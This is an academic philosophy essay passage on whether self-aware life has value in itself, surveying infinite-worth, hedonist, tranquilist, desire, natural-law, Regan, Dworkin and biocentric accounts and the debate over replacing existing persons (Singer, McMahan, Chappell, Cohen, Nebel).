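Andrew Lee's argument that life itself is neutral concerns how much a person benefits from being alive for a given time. The worth that Velleman defends is not a benefit, and it doesn't accumulate, so a woman of eighty is not worth four times as much as she was at twenty. Lee's examples of an endless grey life and a minute of agony are therefore not counterexamples to the claim that people have this worth.

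This protection also means that a person's worth can't compensate for her suffering. Ana's worth explains why we should care that her life is going badly, but it doesn't make her life better for her. If we add 5 units to her total because she exists, we are treating her existence as a benefit, and Lee's argument applies again. A defender of the claim that self-aware beings are good by default therefore can't use dignity to show that a bad life is worth living.

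### Could a person's worth be infinite?

A person's worth could also be on the same scale as ordinary benefits but infinite, so that no ordinary benefit could match it. In *How Valuable Could a Person Be?*, Rasmussen and Bailey (2020) argue that infinite worth best explains why all people are both extremely and equally valuable. Durham and Pruss give two arguments for this view in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?* The first is that it would be surprising if everyone had exactly the same finite value, whether 10 or 10,000,000, but we would expect equality if everyone's value were infinite.

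The second argument rests on the assumptions that everyone has the same overall value, that this value is the sum of a person's value for her own sake and her usefulness, and that people have the same value for their own sake but differ in usefulness. If their value for their own sake were 100, two people with usefulness of 5 and 7 would have totals of 105 and 107, so they would not be equal overall. If it were infinite, both totals would be infinite and therefore equal.

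The weak point of the second argument is its premise that people are equal *overall*, including in usefulness. During an epidemic of a lung disease, a lung specialist is more useful than most of us. This is consistent with everyone having equal worth, because "equal worth" usually means that people are equally valuable for their own sake. If the claim of equal worth leaves out usefulness, it can't support the second argument.

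Infinite value also causes problems in choices between saving few people and saving many. Durham and Pruss imagine a general who can end a war by bombing a base with 10 soldiers or one with 10,000. If there is only one positive infinity, the two losses are equal, since multiplying infinity by ten or by ten thousand gives infinity. Even a war that killed everyone except one person would not reduce the total value of persons. They also imagine a lifeguard who must choose between a 99% chance of saving ten swimmers and a 1% chance of saving one. Multiplying infinity by either probability gives infinity again, so the two attempts look equally good, even though she should obviously try to save the ten.

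Durham and Pruss therefore suggest using the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that contains many different infinite quantities. If each person is worth an infinite amount *M*, then 10,000 *M* is greater than 10 *M*. For the lifeguard, a 99% chance of saving ten people is worth 0.99 × 10 × *M* = 9.9 *M*, and a 1% chance of saving one person is worth 0.01 *M*, so she should go to the ten.

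| Choice | Only one infinite value | Many infinite values |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 10 people or 10,000 | equal losses | losing 10,000 is a thousand times worse |
| 99% chance of saving ten or 1% chance of saving one | equally good | 9.9 *M* against 0.01 *M* |
| Remove a one-in-a-billion risk to one life or gain any finite benefit | remove the risk | remove the risk |

The drawback is that both of the original arguments fail. With so many infinite values available, there is no more reason to expect people to share one of them than to share a finite value, and *M* + 5 no longer equals *M* + 7. Durham and Pruss settle for near equality, where the difference between two people's values is infinitely small compared with the value of either. They think that Mother Teresa had considerably more value than Stalin but that the two were nearly equal in this sense, which is possible only if both values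 were infinite. Finite values could do almost as well, though. If each person were worth about a million units and they differed by ten, the difference would be one part in a hundred thousand, and people's intuitions are probably not precise enough to rule that out.

The hyperreals don't solve the problem in the last row of the table. Durham and Pruss explain that something of infinite value is worth more than any finite number of ordinary events, such as having lunch or talking to a friend. But a billionth of *M* is still infinite, so removing a one-in-a-billion risk to a stranger's life would be better than giving lunch to any finite number of people. Lunches would affect a choice only when the risks to life on each side were exactly equal. Neither people nor governments act this way. Durham and Pruss mention that US aviation regulators value a life at $9.6 million. One can reply that such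 figures measure what to spend on reducing small risks rather than what a person is worth, but if worth is infinite and we multiply it by probabilities, it is hard to justify a limit on that spending.

Assigning numbers to a person's value may be a mistake. Pruss (2021), in *What does it mean for persons to have infinite value?*, suggests that comparisons, such as one thing being at least as valuable as another, are more basic than amounts of value. Kenneth Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, goes further and argues that sound moral reasoning can't rely on comparing a person's value with that of anything else, including another person. Velleman also thinks that comparing people is the wrong response to their worth.

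Walden starts from the claim that judging one thing more valuable than another commits us to exchanging them on some terms. But some activities depend on the particular people who take part. If you and I go sailing together, it makes no sense to ask whether someone else would be better for *our* sail, because with someone else it would no longer be ours. Friendship and marriage are similar, and they are harder to step back from because they are part of who we are. Extending this to strangers takes a further argument, because we share no such activity with them in the ordinary sense.

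If Walden is right, infinite value is the wrong way to express dignity, because it still ranks people against other things. His view also makes it harder to explain why we should save more people rather than fewer. Suppose Helen can save either one person or two others. Walden rejects the premise that all three are equally valuable, so he can't use the obvious argument that the two together are worth more than the one. He suspects that appealing to people's claims to be saved would run into the same difficulty. Anyone who is sure that Helen should save the two must either find a reason that doesn't depend on comparing their worth or accept that the worth of persons can be compared.

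## Other accounts of the value of sentient life

Kantians think a person's welfare matters because the person matters. Hedonists instead think that good experiences have value, and that a person or a mouse is worth preserving only because it has them. Other philosophers have tied the value of a creature's life to what it wants, to its having a point of view, to its being human, or simply to its being alive. Anyone who finds it obvious that a self-aware being is worth preserving may be relying on one of these views, so it matters where their implications differ.

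### Good experiences

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, argues toward hedonism by elimination. He first considers life as a physical process, made up of movements of matter such as digestion and growth. He sees no reason to want these movements to be of one kind rather than another, or to last longer. If human life is good, he concludes, its goodness must lie in consciousness. But consciousness includes pain, which isn't desirable, so he identifies the ultimate good as desirable consciousness.

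Some writers of Sidgwick's time, influenced by zoology, equated an organism's well-being with its tendency to preserve itself or its species. Sidgwick thought that anyone who considered this idea clearly would reject it. If all life were as undesirable as some parts of his own had been, he would judge any tendency to preserve it "unmitigatedly bad". He thought we are right to value what keeps people alive, but only because we believe that human life, on average, contains more happiness than unhappiness.

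Sidgwick's argument is a good one against defining well-being as survival. It is weaker against the claim that self-aware beings are good by default, because someone who scores existence at 5 can agree that a wholly miserable life isn't worth preserving. She disagrees only with the word "unmitigatedly", which Sidgwick supports with little more than his own judgement.

Stuart Rachels gives a better argument in *Hedonic Value* (1998), starting from doubt about whether anything matters. Physics can describe the whole world without mentioning value, so we need evidence that value exists. Rachels finds it in severe pain, which gives the person who feels it evidence that it is bad in some way. He extends this to milder unpleasant experiences and, partly by analogy, to pleasant ones. Bare existence seems to offer no comparable evidence. Someone with a burnt hand notices that the pain is bad, but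 someone watching a grey field doesn't notice in the same way that watching it is good.

Hedonists have most trouble explaining why killing is wrong. The lecture notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights* mention Regan's example of Aunt Bea, whose death would benefit charities. If the charities would create more happiness than her remaining years contain, a hedonist who always wants the best outcome seems to have to approve of killing her, provided that nobody finds out. Hedonists can reply that people will be happier overall if everyone follows a strict rule against killing. This reply may give the right verdict, but the rule would protect Aunt Bea for the sake of general happiness, while most people think it should protect her for her own sake.

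### Views centred on suffering

Lukas Gloor (2017) would resist Rachels's step from pain to pleasure. *Tranquilism* defends the view that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving, meaning a felt need for something about the experience to change. Experiences therefore differ in value only by how far they fall short of this state. Pleasure is useful because it removes cravings, but deep meditation or absorption in a task is just as good. Gloor finds support in pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it. If their pain isn't bad for them, what is normally bad about pain may be the need for it to stop.

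Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. Two hours of the most intense pleasure of our lives are available nearby, but we would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get there and would remember nothing afterwards. He thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many people will agree, but this doesn't show that we would miss nothing good, since it is also fine to stay on the sofa and miss a wonderful concert down the road.

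One objection to Gloor's view is that holding one's newborn child for the first time is surely better than dozing contentedly. Gloor replies that much of the appeal of such moments comes from their place in a person's life. If the joy came from fake memories, he thinks, choosing between it and the doze would be more like choosing between pizza and potatoes. Pizza gives more pleasure, but someone absorbed in eating potatoes lacks nothing. This reply explains part of the difference in value between the two experiences. It could explain all of it only if the faked joy were no better than the doze, which is much harder to believe.

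A more moderate position has stronger support. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) defines suffering-focused ethics as any view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and most such views allow other things to matter too. Magnus Vinding's *Narrative Self-Deception* cites a pilot study in which Thomas Metzinger asked students at random moments whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger didn't treat the result as significant, and an experience that isn't worth repeating, such as a dull bus ride, isn't necessarily bad.

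Vinding makes a better argument by imagining an offer of ten years of the greatest possible happiness in exchange for some amount of hellish torture. Many people would refuse any such deal. Even someone willing to endure a whole day of torture would get about 3,650 days of bliss in return. This is good evidence that the worst suffering matters far more than the best happiness. But anyone who accepts the deal thinks the bliss is worth something, so the example counts against Gloor's stronger claim.

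Gloor extends tranquilism to unconsciousness, which contains no cravings and so is as good as the best experience. Epicurus's claim that death is nothing to us then follows easily. The hardest case for this view is killing happy people, who want to go on living, to prevent a little suffering. Gloor answers that tranquilism is only a theory of how good experiences are. People also have goals, which may matter in their own right or for the sake of cooperation, so his objection to the killing depends on what the victims want.

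### What the being wants

On a desire account, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. This gives each person authority over her own life. Suppose Nora and Ruth have the same painful illness. Nora wants to endure it until she finishes her novel, while Ruth wants it to be over. A desire theorist can say that living longer is good for Nora and bad for Ruth. The account also protects sleeping people because, as Gloor points out, preferences, unlike cravings, persist through unconsciousness.

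Desire theorists disagree about whether satisfying a desire adds any value. Peter Singer once compared creating a preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference to merely cancelling that debit. According to Vinding, Christoph Fehige similarly holds that we are obliged to satisfy those who have preferences but not to create more satisfied beings.

If Nora has ten equally strong wants and eight are satisfied, adding 1 for each satisfied want and subtracting 1 for each frustrated one gives 8 − 2 = 6. Singer's ledger instead subtracts 1 for every want and adds 1 for each one satisfied, which gives −10 + 8 = −2. If all ten were satisfied, the total would be 0, the same as if she had never existed. Yet the ledger gives a strong reason to keep her alive, because if she died with only three wants satisfied, the total would be −7. So someone can think it important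 to preserve beings that want to live without thinking that their existence makes the world better.

Both ways of counting have trouble with desires that nobody should have. Gloor mentions a being whose creator has made it prefer infinite suffering to non-existence. A desire theorist seems committed to saying that keeping it in agony is good for it. The usual reply is to count only what someone would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly, much as Tooley made an exception for indoctrinated people. But the being might understand its situation perfectly and still want to go on existing.

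The desire theorist must then accept what the theory implies or say that some things aren't worth wanting, which means adopting a different theory. Den Hartogh (1997), in *The values of life*, distinguishes the value something has for a person because she desires or enjoys it from the value it has because it objectively contributes to her well-being.

### Subjects of a life

Tom Regan starts from the individual, unlike hedonists and desire theorists, who start from what happens in the individual's life. *The Case for Animal Rights* (Regan, 2004) describes a subject-of-a-life as a creature that perceives, believes, wants, remembers and anticipates things, and that cares what happens to it. Regan applies the term to mentally normal mammals at least a year old, since he thinks they qualify wherever we draw the line. He has also argued that birds are subjects-of-a-life and that fish may be.

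Regan holds that every subject-of-a-life has inherent value. This value doesn't depend on how happy, talented or useful the individual is, and it doesn't come in degrees, so a raccoon has as much of it as a human. Regan concludes that all subjects-of-a-life have a right to respectful treatment, which forbids harming one of them merely to benefit others. This right directly explains why nobody may kill Aunt Bea for her money. He argues that any reason for denying the right to animals, such as their inability to reason morally, would also exclude some humans with severe mental disabilities.

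The utilitarian R. G. Frey objected that not all human lives are equally valuable. He gave the example of someone with advanced dementia, and said he saw no reason to call a life he wouldn't wish on his worst enemy as valuable as a normal adult's. Regan replies that Frey has confused how well a life is going with the value of the individual living it. Regan is right, but the distinction doesn't show that individuals have such a value. He thinks we must postulate it to get the best moral theory, and he explains it mainly by contrasting it with welfare, merit, usefulness and other kinds of value.

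Regan's claim that all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value is hard to accept. Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, grants that some animals have rights but argues that Regan's position has consequences no reasonable person can accept. Singer argues that since Regan would throw a dog off a crowded lifeboat to save a human life, he should also allow an experiment on a diseased dog to save people with the same disease. Regan answers that nobody is in the lifeboat because someone violated their rights, whereas an experimenter treats the dog as a resource.

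That deals with the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why the dog should be the one to die, since its inherent value equals a person's. Regan can say that the dog loses less by dying. If so, a being's inherent value limits how we may use that being, but we still have to consider what each life would contain when deciding whom to save.

### Human life as a basic good

Philosophers in the natural-law tradition, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, count human life among the basic goods, along with knowledge, friendship and play. They mean that life is worth protecting for its own sake and is part of human well-being, even when someone is unconscious.

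Germain Grisez (1983), in *Christian Moral Principles*, bases his argument that life is good in itself on what a person is. If life were only a means to fulfilment, he reasons, the living body and the fulfilled person would be two separate things, a division he thinks is indefensible. Cato Unbound's *Reply on the Moral Issue* (2012) similarly describes a person's life as "not a possession but the person herself". But one can believe that a person is a living body and still deny that everything the body does, such as digestion, is good for her in itself.

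Tollefsen (2025), in *Natural Law, Sanctity of Life, and Future of Value Arguments*, starts from reasons for action instead:

1. Human life and health give us a reason to pursue them without any further purpose.
2. A good gives reasons to pursue or protect it, and never in itself a reason to destroy it.
3. So destroying one good for the sake of another could be reasonable only if the good gained were greater.
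4. When someone has a real choice between goods, neither is greater, because each offers something the other lacks.
5. So it is never reasonable to kill a human being intentionally for the sake of another good.

Tollefsen makes no exception for killing as punishment or to end a friend's suffering. His argument covers only killing in which death is the aim or the means, so it leaves open when a doctor may stop a burdensome treatment and accept that the patient will die.

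The fourth step is the weakest, because an option can offer something unique and still be worse. A patient in agony who lives for another hour may hear a song he likes and would otherwise miss, but that doesn't mean we can't compare the song with the hour of agony. The argument also seems to forbid a teacher from stopping a game so that the children will learn, since play and knowledge are both basic goods. Tollefsen could say that the teacher only accepts the loss of the game, but stopping it seems to be her means of getting the children to learn.

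Echeñique (2016), in *Human Life as a Basic Good*, disputes the natural-law claim that human life is good in itself. Natural-law writers tell a suicidal person that his pain or loneliness is bad, not his life. Echeñique points out that this would be just as true if life were neutral. Some of them also argue that happiness is good, that the parts of a good thing must be good, and that being alive is part of being happy. He replies that, by the same reasoning, misery is bad, the parts of a bad thing must be bad, and being alive is part of being miserable. Life can't be both good and bad in itself, so he concludes that it is neither.

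This goes too far. If both arguments have a false premise, neither gives us a reason to accept its conclusion, but either conclusion could still be true. The false premise may be the one about parts, since a betrayal is bad even though it involves trust, which is good. Echeñique does show that the value of happiness isn't enough to establish the value of life.

### Lives that have already begun

Dworkin (1993), in *Life's Dominion*, defends a value that calls for preserving human lives but not for creating more of them. He thinks most people treat human life as sacred without believing that the more lives there are, the better. People treat great art the same way. Dworkin didn't wish there were more paintings by Tintoretto, but he would have been appalled if someone had destroyed one.

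Dworkin traces the sacredness of life to creative investment. Nature or God produces a complex organism, and then parents, culture and eventually the person herself shape the life she leads. A premature death is bad because it frustrates this investment. This explains judgements that counting lost years can't. A newborn loses more years than a teenager, but most people think the teenager's death is worse. If lost years were all that mattered, we would also have as much reason to grieve over contraception as over an early death. McMahan can explain the difference between the newborn and the teenager by the teenager's stronger connection to her future, but Dworkin's account also covers an embryo, which has no such connection.

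A review in The New York Review of Books compares Dworkin's sacred value to a new planet that astronomers posit to explain how the others move. Individual rights and interests can't explain what people on either side of the abortion debate believe, so we need a further value that does. This is a good reason to think that people believe in such a value, but a weaker reason to think they are right, because their beliefs about life and death might have a psychological explanation instead.

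It is also unclear why past investment should matter. Having spent years on a hopeless business is no reason to keep it going. Dworkin can reply that he doesn't always favour preserving a life. If a fetus has a condition that would make the child's life short and very limited, ending the pregnancy wastes what nature has invested, but letting it continue may waste the hopes and efforts of the child and its parents as well. He thinks conservatives give more weight to nature's investment and liberals to the human one. The reply is reasonable, but it means that two people who both regard life as sacred may disagree about whether to preserve a particular life.

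### Everything alive

Albert Schweitzer, in *The Ethic of Reverence for Life*, values all life, including plants. He starts from the thought that he is life that wills to live, surrounded by other life that wills to live, and he feels bound to revere it as he does his own. An ethical person, he says, doesn't ask how much a creature can feel, because "to him life as such is sacred". Such a person lifts a stranded worm off the pavement, and on a summer evening would rather work in a stuffy room than open the window and let insects fly into the lamp. Schweitzer thinks we may injure living things only when we must. A farmer may mow a thousand flowers to feed his cows, but he shouldn't knock the head off another one for fun on his way home.

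It is hard to say in what sense a flower *wills* anything. According to *Rethinking Reverence for Life*, Schweitzer was influenced by Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that ultimate reality is will. Readers who don't share that belief may see the flower's will as only a metaphor. Schweitzer's ethical person also refuses to shatter an ice crystal, which isn't alive.

Paul Taylor's *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) sets out a life-centred theory that doesn't depend on will. According to the university notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, Taylor holds that every organism directs its activity towards its own good. A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree without causing it pain. Taylor also argues that humans aren't superior to other organisms. When we rank mathematics above climbing trees, we are judging by what is good in a human life, and climbing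 is worth more to a monkey. He concludes that all organisms have equal inherent worth.

Critics ask why we should care what happens to a plant if the plant doesn't. Taylor replies that a being can have interests without having wants. But a guided missile also pursues a goal, and Taylor doesn't want to say that missiles have worth. He says that a machine's needs are really ours, as when we say that a car needs oil. This works for cars, but it is less clear why goals that come from natural selection should matter morally when goals that come from an engineer don't.

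Gene Spitler objected that on Taylor's view it would be as bad to kill a wildflower as a human being, and Taylor answered him in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). Part of the answer must be that other considerations can override Taylor's duties not to harm organisms or interfere with them, as the notes *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism* describe. Lombardi's *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights* (1983) proposes that living things have different levels of worth depending on their capacities. This is easier to believe, but it implies that a person's worth comes mostly from capacities such as thinking and very little from being alive.

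### Five cases

The table shows whether each account gives a reason to keep a being alive, assuming nobody else is affected. "Neutral" means that the being's experiences are neither good nor bad on balance.

| Account | Contented animal with no sense of its future | Self-aware being with a neutral life | Self-aware being in pain that nobody can relieve | Human body in permanent coma | Thinking being that feels nothing |
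|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good by default | little, apart from its pleasures | yes | some, or none if pain switches it off | no | yes, if it is conscious |
| Hedonism | yes | no | no, a reason against | no | no |
| Tranquilism | no | no | no, a reason against | no | no |
| Desire accounts | only for its present wants | if it wants to live | if it wants to live | only for earlier wishes | if it can have wants |
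| Regan | yes, if it is a subject-of-a-life | yes | its value is unchanged | open | open |
| Natural law | no | yes, if human or similar | yes, and killing is always wrong | yes | if it can share human goods |
| Dworkin | perhaps, as a work of nature | yes, if human | depends on the investment | depends on the investment | unclear |
| Reverence for life | yes | yes | yes, but other reasons can override it | yes | only if it is alive |

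Some of these disagreements are about what is valuable, and others are about who counts. We can tell them apart by asking whether both sides think the being's interests matter. Hedonists and Gloor agree that hurting the contented animal would be bad. Their disagreement about killing it painlessly is about value, because hedonists think its future pleasures would be good and Gloor doesn't. Natural-law writers disagree with Regan about who counts. They also oppose cruelty to animals, but they don't include animals among the beings whose lives we may never intentionally take. Regan's answer is uncertain here, because his subjects-of-a-life anticipate the future. He claims only that being one is sufficient for inherent value, so other animals may have it too.

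In the neutral case, the dispute is almost entirely about value. Everyone agrees that the being matters enough for its pain to be bad, and the question is whether anything is good about its continuing without net pleasure or pain. Gloor's answer depends on why its life is neutral. If it feels calm all day, Gloor considers every moment perfect, though no better than unconsciousness. If its pleasures and pains cancel out, a hedonist scores the day at zero, but Gloor thinks the pains make it bad. Regan and the defender of the default claim both answer yes, but Regan means that others must respect the being, and he needn't think that its existence makes the world better.

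Accounts that give the same answer in the neutral case can differ about pain. Sidgwick denied that the hours a martyr spends under torture are desirable in themselves, even if the martyr has a duty to endure them. A defender of the pro tanto reading thinks those hours still contain something good, which the pain can outweigh. Tollefsen agrees that the pain is bad but forbids killing to end it, because he thinks no one may weigh life against relief. So he disagrees with Sidgwick partly about value and partly about what people may do. Regan's view rules out sacrificing the martyr for others but doesn't settle whether to prolong his life, since ending it for his own sake might be consistent with respect.

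The coma case arose in court with Tony Bland, who was injured in the Hillsborough football disaster in 1989. Fisher writes in *On Not Starving the Unconscious* that Bland breathed, yawned and started at loud noises, but that his doctors believed he had no perceptions, thoughts or feelings and would never recover them. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed his doctors to stop feeding him. Jonathan Glover argues that, from a person's own point of view, permanent coma is no better or worse than death. Natural-law writers reply that people don't always prefer what they have reason to prefer.

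Joseph Boyle points out that families and nurses have chosen to keep patients alive in comas they knew to be irreversible, and infers that life is good even without a further purpose. Echeñique answers that these families and nurses may have felt social pressure or still hoped for a miracle, and that other people choose to end such lives because they consider them worthless. In support of the same conclusion as Boyle, Tollefsen argues that a visitor shouldn't mock an unconscious patient, and that friends have reason to play music the patient used to enjoy. But people also shouldn't mock a dead man at his funeral, so these reasons may come from respect for the person the patient used to be.

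*The Dignity of Human Life* gives a more telling example. It argues that using a living, unconscious body to train surgeons in amputation is an indignity, even if the patient volunteered in advance. Few people object to medical students practising on donated corpses, so anyone who objects only to using the unconscious body seems to think that being alive makes a difference. Those who see no difference will probably agree with Glover.

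Much of this dispute concerns whether anyone remains who can benefit. Dworkin shows that we can think something of value remains without settling that question. A reviewer of his book in the London Review of Books remarks that our culture reserves rights for beings that have a point of view and in some sense value themselves. A tree may be valuable without having rights, and a defender of Dworkin can think of a comatose body in the same way, without implying that it counts as someone.

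The accounts differ mainly about whether a being that thinks but feels nothing, such as Mogensen's Artemis, counts. Hedonists and Gloor find nothing in its life that could be good or bad for it. Desire theorists may count it if they think that wanting something doesn't require feeling. The default claim covers it only if it has experiences. Natural-law writers may count it too, because Tollefsen would treat intelligent extraterrestrials as human in the relevant sense if we could share goods such as life, knowledge, play and friendship with them. Artemis could share knowledge with us, though friendship might be difficult without feelings. Taylor would give Artemis the same worth as any other living organism if she is one, but less if she is a robot.

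## Keeping an existing being or replacing it

Suppose Cara enjoys her life, wants to go on living and has a future worth 50 units of welfare. Someone kills her painlessly in her sleep and creates Dan, a new self-aware being whose future is worth 55. Nobody else is better or worse off. If only the amount of welfare counts, the replacement makes the world better by 5 units, but most people would think it terribly wrong.

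Adding value for existence doesn't give us a reason to object to replacing Cara with Dan. If a self-aware being's existence is worth 5, as in Ana's case, then keeping Cara alive is worth 55 and Dan's life is worth 60, so the exchange still gains 5. The belief that it is good for self-aware beings to exist is not by itself a reason to keep Cara in particular. To object to the exchange, we need something that counts in favour of Cara but not of Dan.

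Killing Cara may violate her rights, whatever the totals are. But suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that could either save Cara from an illness or enable an infertile couple to conceive Dan. The doctor wouldn't kill anyone by choosing Dan, but most people would still want her to save Cara.

### Singer's replaceability argument

The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating meat by arguing that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without that demand there would be far fewer pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that killing an animal is no loss if we replace it with another whose life will be as pleasant as the rest of the first animal's life would have been.

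Utilitarians who hold the *total view*, on which we should maximise the sum of welfare even by creating new beings, have to accept replacement in principle. The *prior existence view* counts only the welfare of beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do. The usual complaint about the total view is that it treats sentient beings as vessels for welfare, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as we can pour its contents into another without spilling any. Singer warns against taking this comparison too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, can't exist outside a conscious being.

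He also points out that the argument applies to humans with similar minds. He imagines parents who can order a clone of their child, genetically altered so that it never develops beyond infancy. It lives happily until doctors painlessly kill it for its organs, and the money they receive pays for another clone. Anyone who uses the replaceability argument to defend eating meat must accept this too, unless they favour humans merely because of their species.

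Singer thinks that self-aware beings are different because they want things in the future. If an animal has no such wants, then killing it in its sleep and replacing it is, from its own point of view, no different from letting it wake up. Cara went to sleep wanting to finish what she had started, and Dan's birth doesn't make up for that. (Singer had earlier suggested applying the total view to merely sentient beings and the prior existence view to self-aware ones. *Practical Ethics* dropped the suggestion in its second edition, according to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009).)

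The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that cows and chickens, like the dog waiting at the door, have wants for the future. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed that the line isn't clear-cut and mentioned a goose that seemed to anticipate the future.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a more serious objection. If other people's preferences can outweigh Cara's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences, created to take its place, outweigh it too? Singer answered by comparing a new preference to a debit in a ledger. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. Satisfying Dan's wants would only cancel the debits we entered by creating him, so it can't compensate for frustrating Cara's.

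McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that thirst is a misleading example of a desire. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if we are going to stay alive, and categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, while wanting to raise a child or write a book is categorical. If satisfying even a categorical desire only brought our welfare back to zero, a theory that measures welfare by desires would imply that no one's life could be worth living.

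Singer avoids that conclusion by also counting things such as happiness, love and knowledge as valuable, whatever anyone prefers. But McMahan argues that this makes Cara replaceable again. If the happiness in new lives can outweigh frustrated desires, then enough of it can outweigh Cara's desire to live. If it can never outweigh them, creating anyone is wrong, because everyone has some desires that go unsatisfied. This argument seems decisive against Singer's way of exempting persons. Singer later became a hedonistic utilitarian, and McMahan describes his discussion of replaceability since then as brief and inconclusive.

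Singer also supports replaceability with a case of Derek Parfit's. A pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure her fetus of a disability, while another woman refuses to wait three months before conceiving, although any child she conceives now will have the same disability. The women seem to act equally wrongly, even though the second woman's child would never have existed if she had waited. McMahan replies that the same number of people will exist whatever these women do, whereas replacing someone means creating a person when we could have created nobody. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Each adds 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do either.

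### Separate people and total welfare

A utilitarian can reject the view that people are mere vessels for pleasure and pain. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, distinguishes wanting there to be less pain in the world from wanting Bob to suffer less for Bob's sake. Someone who wants only less pain in the world cares about experiences and not about the people who have them. Chappell thinks utilitarians should say that pleasure is good because it is good for whoever feels it.

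Chappell also imagines Connie, who has only enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people. She sees that the total welfare will be the same either way, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. He thinks she should feel torn instead, because each person's welfare is a separate thing worth wanting.

In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) quotes Seth Lazar, who suspects a straw man here. Lazar argues that total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must value the parts for their own sake too. But this doesn't seem to follow in Chappell's earlier example, in which you are offered a massage of your left foot or your right. If both would be equally pleasant, you want the pleasure and don't care which foot it comes from. It is at least possible to think of people as Connie does,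 whether or not any real utilitarian does.

A utilitarian who cares about Cara and Dan separately will regret Cara's death but still favor replacing her, because Dan's future is worth 55 and hers is worth 50. Chappell therefore suggests that it is bad in itself for death to cut short someone's important plans. If this counts for −8 in Cara's case, replacing her makes the world worse by 3, but it would make the world better by 2 if Dan's future were worth 60.

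### Cohen's defence of existing value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a conservative bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He remained a socialist and opposed the Conservative Party. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's papers, a proposal that All Souls, his Oxford college, should accept outside funding prompted him to write about conservatism.

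Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, gives this bias three sources:

- We can value something as the particular valuable thing it is. If you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the old statue as a mere vessel for beauty.
- We can value something for its relation to us. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser, though he didn't think it was especially valuable.
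- We should accept some things as given. Cohen found something repugnant in wanting to shape everything to our own purposes.

All three reasons could apply to Cara. She is a particular person, she is someone's friend, and it seems arrogant to keep trying to improve on who exists. Cohen puts most weight on the value of particular things, which would still be a reason to keep Cara if she had no friends.

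In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the paper, Ralf Bader takes Cohen to mean that existing things have some extra value. On this reading, we should replace something only if the improvement is greater than its extra value. If Cara's extra value is 10, keeping her is worth 60, so Dan's future of 55 is not enough to justify replacing her. Eve, whose future would be worth 63, could replace her.

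But once someone has created Dan, he will exist too and be worth 65, so we should be glad afterwards of an exchange we should have refused beforehand. It also becomes wrong to replace him with Eve, although we should have chosen Eve over him while Cara was alive. Bader adds that if existing good things deserve extra protection, existing bad things may deserve extra hostility. We might then repeatedly replace something bad with something slightly worse and count each step as an improvement.

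Bader concludes that giving extra value to the bearers of value doesn't capture the thought that they themselves matter. This seems right, because the complaint was that adding up welfare makes Cara replaceable. With extra value for Cara, we would still replace her if the gain in welfare were large enough. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status that we should respect, much as Kantians say that persons have dignity.

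### Nebel's three conservatisms

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of why we should keep things that we could replace.

Nebel uses the name *existential conservatism* for Cohen's view that we have a reason to preserve anything that exists and is valuable for its own sake. He thinks the view leaves this reason unexplained. If you lost one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another of hers that was valuable in the same way and to the same degree, it isn't obvious that you would have more to regret than if both dresses were merely useful.

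Existential conservatism also seems to protect too much. We have no reason to make a chalk drawing on a pavement last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available. And the view favours whatever exists now over what we have just lost. Nebel imagines All Souls College turning itself into, among other things, a Christian rock label. If the new institution has some value, existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep it but no reason to bring back the old college.

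According to *attitudinal conservatism*, which Nebel attributes to Samuel Scheffler, we have a reason to preserve things that are worth valuing if we do value them. Valuing something in this sense means being attached to it, and we can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This view handles the earlier cases better. We may value the chalk drawing partly because it will fade, we want pleasant sensations without growing attached to any one of them, and the fellows of All Souls may stay attached to the college as it was.

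But we also seem to have reasons to preserve things that we don't value. Nebel doesn't value opera, yet he thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear if he could easily prevent this. We also seem to have reasons to preserve a wilderness that no human has seen, though no one can be acquainted with it. This problem is more worrying with people. If Cara were a hermit whom nobody knew, no one else would have a reason of this kind to save her.

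Nebel's own proposal, *object-affecting conservatism*, is that if something has status-value, we have a reason to preserve it when, and because, continuing to exist is good for *it*. Something has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake, and Nebel thinks people do. Cara loses a future worth 50 if she dies, but Dan loses nothing if we never create him, because he never exists. Many philosophers accept that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, so concern for Dan's sake gives us no reason to create him.

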